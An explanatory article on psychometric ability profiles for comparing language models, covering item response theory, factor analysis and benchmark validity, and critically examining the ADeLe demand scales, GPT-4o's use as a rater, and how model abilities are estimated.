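# Ability-profile benchmarks for comparing AI models

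## What an ability profile is and how abilities are measured

An ability profile describes an AI model by its levels on several named abilities, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Most AI tests produce a single score, which can be the same for a model strong in mathematics but weak in spatial reasoning and a model with the opposite strengths. A profile is meant to show such differences. Researchers who build profiles for language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, which answer questions and carry out tasks in words) take many of their methods from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measuring mental abilities.

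Researchers measure models' abilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers give it to many models to compare them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the stored one. The main result is usually an average, the percentage of items that the model got right.

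That average is little help in predicting how a model will do on the next task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Someone who knows only this figure has to give every problem, routine or very hard, the same four-in-five chance of being solved. The figure is also a poor guide to the model's scores on other mathematics benchmarks. Part of the problem, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, is that an average gives a question that nearly every model solves as much weight as one that sharply separates strong models from weak ones.

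### Performance and ability

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model multiplies pairs of whole numbers, and that the difficulty of an item is the number of digits in each number. The model gets 88% of two-digit problems right, 73% of three-digit problems, 50% of four-digit, 27% of five-digit and 12% of six-digit ones. Its average is just over 80% on an easy set, half two-digit and half three-digit, and just under 20% on a hard set, half five-digit and half six-digit. The averages differ because the sets differ in difficulty, while the model's ability to multiply is the same.

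The drop was in performance, which is the share of a given set of items that a model gets right. Performance depends on both the model and the set, so it can change when the set does. Ability is an estimated property of the model alone. Combined with an item's difficulty, it gives the model's chance of success on that item. By a common convention in psychometrics, a model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. In this example, that difficulty is 4 regardless of which set is used.

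Zhou and colleagues make the same point with real answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct averaged 62% on about 3,800 items that mainly required knowledge of natural science. Repeating the hardest of those items 500 times would lower the average to below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3. Something similar happens whenever benchmark makers add harder questions because models can now solve the old ones.

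Reports on AI models often include a radar chart, a web-shaped diagram with one spoke for each field. Most of these charts plot average scores, so they are not ability profiles, though readers may mistake them for one. A spoke for coding shows the share of a particular set of coding items that the model got right, and it would be longer if the items were easier. Readers also can't safely compare one spoke with another, since a model may score 70% in coding and 50% in law only because the law questions were harder.

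However, ability is a stable measure only to the extent that success falls steadily as difficulty rises, and language models don't always fit this pattern. They may solve very hard college mathematics and then make mistakes in basic arithmetic. One response is to rate difficulty on several scales, since a problem that involves easy mathematics may still require close attention to a long text. This is much of the reason for using a profile instead of a single ability.

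### The item response curve

The percentages in the multiplication example come from a formula. It belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and item difficulty together from patterns of answers. Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and Paul Lazarsfeld developed the theory independently in the 1950s and 1960s, and the makers of large examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination now rely on it. A basic form of the curve is:

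P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(ability − difficulty)))

P(success) is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the model gets the item right. The model's ability and the item's difficulty are on the same scale, so one can subtract difficulty from ability. The exponential function, exp, raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The symbol k is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty.

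The invented model has an ability of 4, and k is 1. For a three-digit problem, the difference between ability and difficulty is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance of success is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is exactly 0.5, whatever the value of k. An item with a larger k better separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. When k is 3, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds about 95% of the time, and a model one unit below it succeeds about 5% of the time.

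Rasch's version of the curve gives all items the same k. Another version adds a floor for guessing, because a candidate who knows none of the answers still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The research institute Epoch AI uses this method for its capability index.

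The analyst doesn't know the abilities or difficulties beforehand and has to estimate them from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and values of k that best reproduce the pattern of right and wrong answers. An item that only strong models solve is rated difficult, and a model that solves difficult items is rated strong. These estimates depend on each other, but the table usually holds enough information to determine them together. The analyst still has to set the scale's zero and unit by convention, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, leaves every predicted chance of success unchanged. An ability of 2.6 therefore has meaning only in relation to the other values on the scale.

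More seriously, one model's result can depend on which other models were in the table. Zhou and colleagues call such a measure populational. This matters less for people, because one large sample of test-takers resembles the next, but the supply of AI models is small and changes within months. Takayama and Shimizu point out that analysts may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models from which to estimate the properties of many more items. Asking one model the same question many times may reduce the noise in its answers, but it does not add another independent test-taker. Takayama and Shimizu also warn against reading too much into the word "ability", which they use to mean performance within a specified benchmark domain and testing procedure, not a general measure of intelligence.

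### Where the dimensions come from

The curve above describes one ability at a time. A profile needs a list of abilities, which researchers have chosen in three ways. Some define the list in advance, based on a theory about what tasks demand, as Zhou and colleagues did for ADeLe, their system of rating scales. Others borrow the list that psychologists use for human intelligence tests, as the AGI (artificial general intelligence) score does. Others start without a list and infer latent factors, which are dimensions that the analyst identifies by seeing which scores rise and fall together.

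Each of these approaches has problems. Abilities taken from a theory have readable names, but naming an ability does not show that it exists separately in models. The human list is based on decades of evidence, but all of it is about people, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that concepts such as working memory or processing speed are very informative about machines. Latent factors reflect how models score, but they have no names and may change when new models are added to the data.

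Factor analysis is the usual method for finding latent, or hidden, factors. Suppose several hundred people take six tests. People who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on reading and verbal analogies, while those who are good at mentally rotating shapes tend to be good at jigsaws and map reading. If the link between the two groups of tests is weaker, two hidden factors account for most of the variation in the six scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic model as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of observed scores, f is the shorter list of a test-taker's levels on the hidden factors, and e is error. L is a table of weights, or loadings, that show how strongly each test depends on each factor.

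In exploratory factor analysis, the computer estimates every loading freely. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first sets some loadings to zero, for example on the assumption that a vocabulary test should not depend on spatial ability, and then checks how well the model fits the data. Both methods produce only numbers, so a person has to look at the tests with high loadings on a factor and decide whether "verbal ability" is a fair name for what they share.

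Psychologists used this method to build Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the source of the human list. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, describes it as the most widely recognised psychometric classification of cognitive abilities and the cornerstone of most major individually administered intelligence tests. The theory has three levels. The top level is one general ability, called g, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving novel problems), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned from schooling and culture), working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The lowest level contains narrow abilities, such as deduction and associative memory. Studies differ on the number of abilities. *General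 Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* gives 17 broad ones.

The theory is less unified than its name suggests. According to McGrew, the test author Richard Woodcock proposed the name to John Horn and John Carroll in 1999 for practical reasons, and Horn and Carroll never agreed about g. Horn held that g was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll believed in g, though he conceded that it might turn out to be a mathematical artefact. Critics have added that test developers designed one family of tests around the theory and then used the results to support it. McGrew, who helped develop those tests, considers this objection out of date, and later analyses of other test batteries give the theory some independent support.

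The structure may not carry over to machines, because factor analysis describes how the members of a population differ from one another. Kearns gives reasons to doubt that AI models form a population in the required sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing, and the field changes too quickly for factors to become stable. Model size also affects so many scores that a factor may reflect size more than any ability. Models' scores rise together across fields, much as people's do, but Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open whether this is due to a general capability or merely to companies working on every field at once.

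### Reliability, validity and contamination

However a dimension was chosen, its usefulness depends on the test that measures it. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. If a model's attention level is 4 on Monday and 2.5 on Tuesday, with the model and the test unchanged, the test has low reliability. Takayama and Shimizu cite an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, returned varying probabilities for identical queries, even at settings that should have removed the randomness. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

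Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A test of mathematical reasoning lacks it if models fail mainly because they put their answers in the wrong format. Such a test could still be reliable, producing the same misleading score every time. Kearns describes the usual check. If two mathematics benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and their scores should agree more closely with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If all three agree equally well, there is no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered some evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want.

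Predictive validity is how well a measurement predicts success on tasks outside the test. Bean and colleagues again use the AIME as an example. Its problem writers choose numbers that candidates can handle without a calculator, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Bean and colleagues treat predictive validity as part of construct validity, but it is useful to consider it separately because a test may predict well for reasons that have little to do with the ability in its title.

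Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on a competition problem and its solution can reproduce the answer without solving the problem. Some benchmark makers therefore use held-out items, which they keep private so that nobody can train a model on them. Estimating abilities instead of averaging scores does not remove the problem, because both methods use the same right and wrong answers. It may make the problem worse when the memorised items are hard, since a correct answer to a hard item can count as evidence of high ability.

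## How ADeLe rates the demands of tasks

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, describes tasks and models on the same scales. Raters judge how much of each ability an item requires. Researchers then test a model on the rated items and estimate its abilities from how its success rate falls as the requirements rise. Zhou and colleagues released the method as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

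An item's demand level is the level a rater gives it on one scale, and its demand profile is the list of its levels on all the scales. The rater assigns a demand level by reading the question, so unlike a difficulty estimated by item response theory, it doesn't change when new models appear. However, its quality depends on the definition of the scale and the rater's judgement.

### The eighteen scales

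Zhou and colleagues started from a list of 14 general capabilities that earlier researchers had drawn from human psychology, studies of animal cognition and AI. In 2021, Tolan and colleagues had used the list to mark whether various work tasks and AI benchmarks required each capability, yes or no. Zhou and colleagues kept the seven capabilities that apply to text, dropping others such as hearing and vision, and replaced the yes or no with levels. They also split three of the seven. For example, comprehension and expression became separate scales because some tasks require understanding a long passage but writing almost nothing.

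This produced 11 cognitive scales. The team added five knowledge scales because reasoning and comprehension alone would not explain success in a scientific field. It also added two scales for other sources of difficulty.

| Group | Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Finding and keeping track of particular details |
| Cognitive | Verbal comprehension | Understanding a text or story |
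| Cognitive | Verbal expression | Putting ideas or stories into words |
| Cognitive | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming concepts, drawing analogies, generalising from examples |
| Cognitive | Identifying relevant information | Telling useful information from useless |
| Cognitive | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering several lines of thought |
| Cognitive | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge |
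| Cognitive | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want, intend and feel |
| Cognitive | Logical reasoning | Applying rules or procedures to premises |
| Cognitive | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| Cognitive | Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding where objects are and how they will interact |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, education, engineering and similar fields |
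| Knowledge | Customary everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up from daily life and the media |
| Knowledge | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science, statistics |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology and similar fields |
| Knowledge | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature, philosophy and similar fields |
| Other | Atypicality | How unlikely it is that the item has appeared in books, tests or online |
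| Other | Volume | How long a competent person needs to read and finish the item |

ADeLe rates atypicality and volume because an item can become harder without requiring more thought. For example, a model that rarely gets a simple addition wrong will still fail fairly often when a question contains ten of them and all ten answers must be right. Without a volume scale, those failures would look like a weakness in quantitative reasoning. The volume scale follows the logarithm of the time an item takes, so each step up multiplies that time by the same factor. Atypicality accounts for the opposite error, in which contamination makes a model look stronger than it is.

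A third measure, unguessability, concerns the question's format. It is the percentage chance of getting the item wrong by guessing or following obvious cues, which is 75% with four options and 90% with ten. Benchmark makers often make a test harder by adding options, which doesn't change the reasoning required. According to the project's web page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, a program computes unguessability from the number of options, without a rubric. Unguessability isn't one of the 18 demands because it isn't something a model can be good or bad at.

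### What a level means

Each scale has a rubric, a set of written instructions for raters. The rubric describes the ability in general terms, then defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example items for each.

A profile is useful only if level 3 on one scale is comparable with level 3 on another. To achieve this, Zhou and colleagues linked the levels to how rare success would be among people. An item's level is the lowest number *l* for which at least 95% of groups of 10^*l* people would include someone who answers correctly. (The preprint has "highest" here, but larger groups are always more likely to include such a person, so the rule works only with "lowest".)

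If a share p of people can solve an item, the chance that a group of n people includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Take an item that one person in 100 can solve. A group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including a solver, while a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one, so the item is at level 3. The same calculation gives the range for every level:

| Level | Group size | Share of people who can solve the item | Rough stage of education, for the knowledge scales |
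|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more | None |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% | Elementary school |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% | Middle school |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% | High school |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% | Undergraduate |
| 5+ | 100,000 or more | Under 0.03% | Graduate |

The rule began with the knowledge scales. Zhou and colleagues noticed in education statistics that about a tenth as many people reach each stage as reach the one before, and they extended this pattern to the other scales as a rule of thumb.

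People and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, agreed on the ratings of the following example items. A problem at level 2 for knowledge of formal sciences asks for the length of a 4 cm by 6 cm picture after it is enlarged proportionally to a width of 10 cm. A geometry problem about reflecting one corner of a triangle across the opposite side is at level 3 for quantitative reasoning. A problem at level 5 on the same scale asks whether there is a polynomial of a certain kind that distinguishes perfect squares from all other whole numbers.

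### Rating one item

The Sally-Anne task is a well-known test of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

A rater applies one rubric at a time. The item requires mind modelling because the answer depends on separating what Sally believes from what is true. Zhou and colleagues suggest it may be at level 4 on that scale. It involves no numbers, so quantitative reasoning is at 0. They give only these two levels, but the definitions of the other scales suggest roughly where the item would fall. Knowledge of natural sciences would also be at 0. Attention would be low because there is only one object and two places to follow, and volume would be low because the story takes seconds to read. Atypicality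 would be very low, since the story appears in many psychology textbooks. If the child has to choose between the basket and the box, unguessability is 50%.

When a change makes an item harder, the profile shows which demand rose, whereas an average score would only fall. Putting ten such stories in one question, and requiring the child to get them all right, would raise the item's volume rating but not its mind-modelling rating. A new plot with the same structure would raise its atypicality rating.

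The example also shows a weakness in the levels. Most children pass the Sally-Anne task by about the age of five, yet level 4 should mean that fewer than three people in a thousand can solve the item. The preprint says only that the task "may be" at level 4, but the supplement to the *Nature* version contains a similar case. The human raters and GPT-4o both put a four-option question about whether a celebrity should respond to gossip at level 5 for mind modelling. That level implies that fewer than one person in 3,000 could solve it, which is hard to believe, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues call such cases strange and suggest that either both raters were wrong or something outside the scales affected the result.

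The likely reason is that raters never see how many people solve an item. They compare it with the descriptions and examples in the rubric, and nobody tested the items on thousands of people to check that the levels match the rule. Many more people may therefore reach level 4 in mind modelling than level 4 in chemistry. This matters because readers of a profile will want to compare a model's levels on different scales.

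Zhou and colleagues also describe the scales as ratio scales, like length in metres, on which zero means no demand and level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. They chose the levels with this in mind, but raters assign only whole numbers from 0 to 5, and agreement between raters can't show that one level is double another.

### GPT-4o as the rater

To apply the rubrics widely, Zhou and colleagues collected existing tests, mostly from papers at the main machine learning and language processing conferences of 2024. They looked for tests on which models about as capable as GPT-4 scored below 75%, with objective answers that another model could check. Multiple-choice questions needed at least four options. They excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid answers.

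The team drew 21,996 items, taking up to 500 from each task. A task is a part of a benchmark, such as its biology questions. The team removed about 16% of the items because GPT-4o flagged them as having a doubtful answer key, a subjective answer or ambiguous wording. It later removed about another 12% because two AI graders disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. After these and a few smaller deletions, 16,108 items remained, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

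Rating all the items on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements. The human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so at that pace one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. The team used GPT-4o instead. Each request gave the model one rubric and one item, and instructed it to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5.

To check the results, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items per scale, or 900 in all, with three people rating each item independently. They then met to reach a consensus. Where the highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart, they discussed the item until they agreed, and otherwise they took the majority's level. The team measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

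r_WG = 1 − (variance of the raters' levels) / (variance expected from random ratings)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers generally regard values above 0.7 as good. Before the meeting, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for social sciences and humanities to 0.91 for attention, verbal comprehension and natural sciences. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for verbal expression and natural sciences. The supplement to the *Nature* version has the same figures. One passage of the preprint calls the comparison with GPT-4o a Spearman correlation, which measures whether two raters put items in the same order, but the tables in both versions label it r_WG.

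The index compares the variance in ratings with the variance expected if raters picked among six levels at random, which is about 2.92, so 0.86 does not mean that 86% of the levels matched. Two raters one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives an index of 0.83, and two raters two levels apart get 0.31. An average of 0.86 could therefore mean that GPT-4o and the people were one level apart on four items in five and agreed on the rest, or that they were two levels apart on one item in five and agreed on the rest. By the team's rule, one level is a tenfold difference in how many people can solve an item.

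GPT-4o's ratings were compared with a consensus that the human raters reached through discussion, which had already removed some of their errors. Its 0.86 against their 0.83 therefore doesn't show that it rates better than a person. The raters attributed their disagreements to unfamiliar words, cultural differences, tiredness and items beyond their expertise.

GPT-4o seems to have rated demands too high when it differed widely from the human consensus. Zhou and colleagues print several items on which the two ratings differed by at least two levels, and GPT-4o's was higher each time. For example, it rated a question about the results of fertilisation at 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human raters gave it 0, presumably because the question belongs to biology, a natural science.

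GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it might have misjudged the demands of the same items it failed. The team checked whether it failed more often on items where its ratings differed from the human ratings. The correlation averaged close to zero (−0.06) across the 18 scales, but ranged from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences. Some of that spread is chance, because each scale had only about 50 items, and the check can't rule out a problem on particular scales.

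### What the ratings show about benchmarks

Researchers can use a demand profile to check whether a benchmark tests what its makers say it does. Zhou and colleagues look for two properties. A benchmark has sensitivity if its items cover a wide range of levels on the abilities it is meant to measure. If every item requires level 3 logical reasoning, the test can't separate a model at level 4 from one at level 5. A benchmark has specificity if it tests only the abilities it is meant to measure. A logic test that requires specialist legal knowledge lacks specificity, because a model may fail it without being bad at logic.

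Many of the 20 benchmarks fell short on one or both. The Civil Service Examination questions are meant to measure logical reasoning, but they also have considerable demands on nearly every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, which test reasoning about time, cover only a narrow range of difficulty. MMLU-Pro, which has questions from 14 subject areas, covers a wide range of levels on many scales, so its average score combines many different abilities.

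The same method helps with a dispute over whether language models can reason, in which each side cites different benchmarks. For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues rated a dozen tests that researchers had used as evidence for or against reasoning in these models. SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, is mostly around level 1 for reasoning. MATH500, a selection of competition problems, is mostly at levels 2 and 3. The easy half of OlymMATH is mostly around level 3, and the hard half is mostly at level 4. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had near-perfect scores on the school problems of GSM8K but scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half, so either side could cite it as proof by choosing the test.

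The difficulty of other tests has little to do with reasoning. In their reports, companies often cite results on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, as evidence of reasoning. Its questions reach the top levels for knowledge, but their demand for reasoning is mostly around level 3. GPQA Diamond, the harder selection, requires more knowledge and, if anything, slightly less reasoning.

The team's account of *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, is more open to dispute. That paper tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between pegs. It found that success collapsed as the number of discs grew, and concluded that the models were not really reasoning. Zhou and colleagues reply that more discs mainly add volume, while the reasoning demand stays at a middling level. Their reply assumes that a longer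 procedure takes more work but not harder thinking. Anyone who regards carrying out a long procedure without error as part of reasoning will reject it, and the ratings can't settle the dispute because the distinction is built into the rubrics.

### The validity analysis of 14 benchmarks

The ADeLe Team reduced this kind of comparison to a single percentage for each of 14 benchmarks. For each one, the team sorted abilities into those it is claimed to measure but doesn't, those it is claimed to measure and does, and those it measures without any such claim. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%. Omni-MATH scored 33%, ChemLLMBench 25%, and MMLU-Pro and LiveBench's mathematics section 17% each. The other nine, including the LSAT and SAT admission exams, scored 0%.

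The team gives these percentages without a formula, but they all fit a simple one:

validity = (abilities both claimed and measured) / (all abilities claimed, measured or both)

SciBench's 40% is two of the five abilities that the analysis lists for it. Omni-MATH's 33% is two out of six, ChemLLMBench's 25% is two out of eight, and 17% is one out of six. A benchmark's score therefore falls both when it fails to measure what it claims and with each additional ability it measures.

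A test that scores 0% can still measure something. The Civil Service Examination is supposed to measure logical reasoning but scored 0%, so Zhou and colleagues must have counted logical reasoning as claimed but not measured. They judge whether a benchmark measures an ability by the range of levels its questions require. The exam's questions plainly require logic, but probably all require about the same amount. The exam could still identify a model with very poor logic, though it would be little use for ranking good ones.

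The percentages are also fragile because the lists are short. TimeQA's list has only two abilities (quantitative and logical reasoning, and everyday knowledge), so a different decision about one of them could move the score from 0% to 50%. The lists also vary in detail. SciBench's list treats metacognition as one ability, while Omni-MATH's includes only one of its three subscales, and dividing SciBench's entry into three would change its 40% score. Translating a benchmark's description into ADeLe's scales also takes judgment, especially when the description is as broad as the SAT's stated aim of testing "critical thinking, problem-solving and analytical skills". The analysis is good evidence that benchmarks often test more than they claim to, or test too narrow a range of what they claim, but its ordering of the 14 benchmarks is much less reliable.

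Some unwanted demands are unavoidable. A written test of legal reasoning has to require verbal comprehension, and a chemistry test has to require knowledge of chemistry. ADeLe's makers therefore prefer to pick individual items from many benchmarks by their demand profiles, rather than throw out every impure benchmark. The new test can then cover the wanted ability at several levels while keeping the other demands low.

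### Overlapping scales and thin coverage

Two scales that always rise together may measure the same ability. Across the battery, two pairs of scales correlate above 0.8. Both pairs include conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, a scale that also correlates strongly with the metacognition scales and logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that two scales are redundant only if no item could be high on one and low on the other. Such items can exist even when the correlation is 0.8, and a different choice of benchmarks might lower the correlation.

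This is a fair defence of the concepts, but it doesn't help much with the present battery. If few items separate abstraction from logical reasoning, few can show that a model is better at one than the other. Some of the correlation may also come from the rater. GPT-4o could choose higher levels on many rubrics when a question looks difficult, even though it sees the rubrics one at a time. Comparing the correlations in GPT-4o's ratings with those in human ratings would help separate the two explanations.

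The benchmarks also cover some abilities poorly. Mind modelling and spatial reasoning are at level 0 in most of them. Mind modelling is the highest demand, or ties for it, in only about 300 items, compared with more than 7,000 for applied sciences. Verbal expression is similarly scarce, partly because the team excluded long answers. These gaps reflect what AI researchers were testing in 2024, and newer items could fill them, but for now any statement about a model's social ability depends on a small and rather odd set of questions.

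Thin coverage can also inflate the agreement figures. The r_WG index compares raters with someone who picks all six levels equally often. When a question obviously involves no other people, any sensible rater gives it a 0 for mind modelling, and each such match raises the average. The team included at least three items at every level in the sample, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

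### Other raters and other lists

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings depend on GPT-4o by giving the rubrics to two other models. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, had an average agreement of 0.83 with the human consensus. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, had 0.74 according to the supplement, though the 18 figures printed beside it average 0.77. The rubrics therefore work with more than one capable rater, but a weaker model applies them less well.

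The two models had similar average agreement with the human raters but differed by subject. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with them better than GPT-4o did in applied sciences (0.88 against 0.75) but worse in formal sciences (0.67 against 0.81), where its score was below the usual threshold for good agreement. Changing the rater could therefore shift the demand profile of a mathematics benchmark in one direction and that of a medical benchmark in another, even if overall agreement hardly changed. The team compared each model with the human raters on the 900 sampled items, but did not report how often the two models chose the same level across all 16,108 items.

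GPT-4o's own ratings are not fully consistent either. The team shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, which should not change what the questions require, and had GPT-4o rate them again. Agreement with the first ratings averaged 0.92, which the supplement calls near perfect. On this index, though, moving half the ratings by one level would also give about 0.92. Everyday knowledge was the least stable scale, at 0.74. Averaging over hundreds of items will remove much of this noise from a benchmark's profile, but a single question's profile is less reliable.

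Changing the list of abilities is harder to test, because two lists with different scales can't be expected to give the same levels. Zhou and colleagues instead compared how well each list predicted models' success. The alternatives included Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into levels, from recalling facts to evaluating arguments, and a classification of the everyday uses of language models. ADeLe's scales predicted success better than either of these or a single rating of general difficulty.

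Neither taxonomy was designed to measure the difficulty of test questions, so both are fairly weak rivals. When the ADeLe Team compared its list with a different set of scales from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it wrote that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers then check which dimensions explain and predict real results. On that view, the 18 scales are a practical starting point that later versions can change. The group that wrote the rubrics also made all the comparisons of raters and lists, so the case for the rubrics would be stronger if outside researchers rated the same items and arrived at similar levels.

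## How ADeLe measures models and predicts their success

Once the items have demand levels, researchers can run a model on all 16,108 items and estimate its ability on each of the 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues also use the demand levels to train a program that predicts whether a model will get a given item right. That program doesn't use the ability profile, so its good predictions are not direct evidence that the profile is accurate.

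Both methods use the same record of right and wrong answers. Two AI graders, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each answer with the stored one and rated it from 1 (surely incorrect) to 5 (surely correct). The team counted ratings below 3 as failures. It checked 100 gradings by hand and found 98 correct.

### Estimating one ability

Most items require several abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed. Items that require only one ability would solve this problem, but very few exist. Researchers can't test every combination of demands either, because 18 scales with six levels each produce about 100 trillion of them.

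Zhou and colleagues therefore keep an item for a given scale only if none of its other demands is higher. They call this selection a dominant slice. For example, one question about a population is at level 2 for identifying relevant information and at 0 or 1 on all the other scales, so they keep it for that scale. A medical calculation is also at level 2 for identifying relevant information, but it is at level 5 for knowledge of applied sciences. A model might fail it for lack of medical knowledge, so the team uses it to estimate ability in applied sciences instead.

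For natural sciences, this selection leaves 3,785 items. The ADeLe Team counts 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The team calculates a model's success rate at each level and fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used in item response theory, to the four points. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct in natural sciences is 4.3.

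The number of items at a level has little effect on this estimate, because every level with at least 100 items gets the same weight. This is why repeating the hardest items 500 times would lower the model's average score but not its estimated ability. A benchmark maker would add new hard items rather than copies, though, and the estimate would hold only if the model did about as well on them as on the old items at the same level. If the new items were harder in some way that the scales don't measure, the estimate would fall too.

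An ability of 4.3 also doesn't mean the model is dependable at level 4. Someone who needs it to be right 95% of the time also has to look at k, the steepness of the curve. On a logistic curve, success reaches 95% at about 2.9/k levels below the ability. This model would be that dependable up to only about level 1.4 if k were 1, but up to about level 3.3 if k were 3. Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and for recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and flatter ones for social sciences and humanities. A profile gives only the 50% points, so it doesn't show these differences.

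Strictly speaking, the team defines ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. If m is the level with 50% success, the area is:

ability = (1/k) × ln(1 + exp(k × m))

For a reasonably good model, the area and the 50% point are almost the same. With k at 1 and m at 4, the area is 4.02. They differ more for weak models. With k still at 1, a model that solves only half the items at level 0 has an m of 0 but an area of 0.69. The team prefers the area because it can't be negative, which suits scales where zero means no ability.

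Using the dominant slice can also attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose a physics problem is at level 4 for quantitative reasoning and level 3 for natural sciences. A model that calculates well but knows little physics will probably fail it. Because the quantitative demand is higher, the failure counts against the model's quantitative reasoning, and the problem is excluded from its natural sciences estimate. The method also treats an item at level 5 on one scale the same as an item at level 5 on all of them, although the second is surely harder. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on how the demands are correlated in the battery, and that the results may be poorly calibrated when few items are pure. A different set of benchmarks could change a model's profile, although adding other models to the study would not.

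### Too few hard items for strong models

The ability estimate is most reliable when a model solves most of the easy items and fails most of the hard ones, because the 50% point then falls within the tested levels. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models in the study, answered 84% of all the items correctly. On some scales, the strongest models solve more than half the items even at level 5, so the team has to extend the curve beyond the data to estimate their ability.

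Several scales also have few items at level 5. The ADeLe Team counts only 19 for attention, 23 for identifying relevant information and 48 for volume, compared with 1,390 for applied sciences. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its observed rate on 19 items can easily be anywhere from 28% to 72%. On 699 items, it would nearly always be between 46% and 54%. The team gives less weight to levels with fewer than 100 items, which limits the effect of a few odd results. But this also means that the hardest items on these scales, which matter most for a strong model, have the least influence.

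Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result of zero success at level 20 so that every curve eventually falls. This point, called the anchor, has half of the total weight in the fit. They consider it plausible given what the levels mean, and it is hard to disagree. If each level divides the number of people who can solve an item by ten, probably nobody who has ever lived could solve one at level 20. However, the anchor gives no information about where between levels 5 and 20 a model begins to fail.

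Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gets 90% of the items right at every level from 1 to 5. A least-squares fit gives it an ability of about 9 with the anchor at level 20, but about 6 with the anchor at level 10. For a weaker model, whose success falls from 90% at level 1 to 20% at level 5, moving the anchor makes almost no difference. Abilities below about 4 therefore depend mostly on a model's answers, while those well above 5 depend heavily on the assumed anchor.

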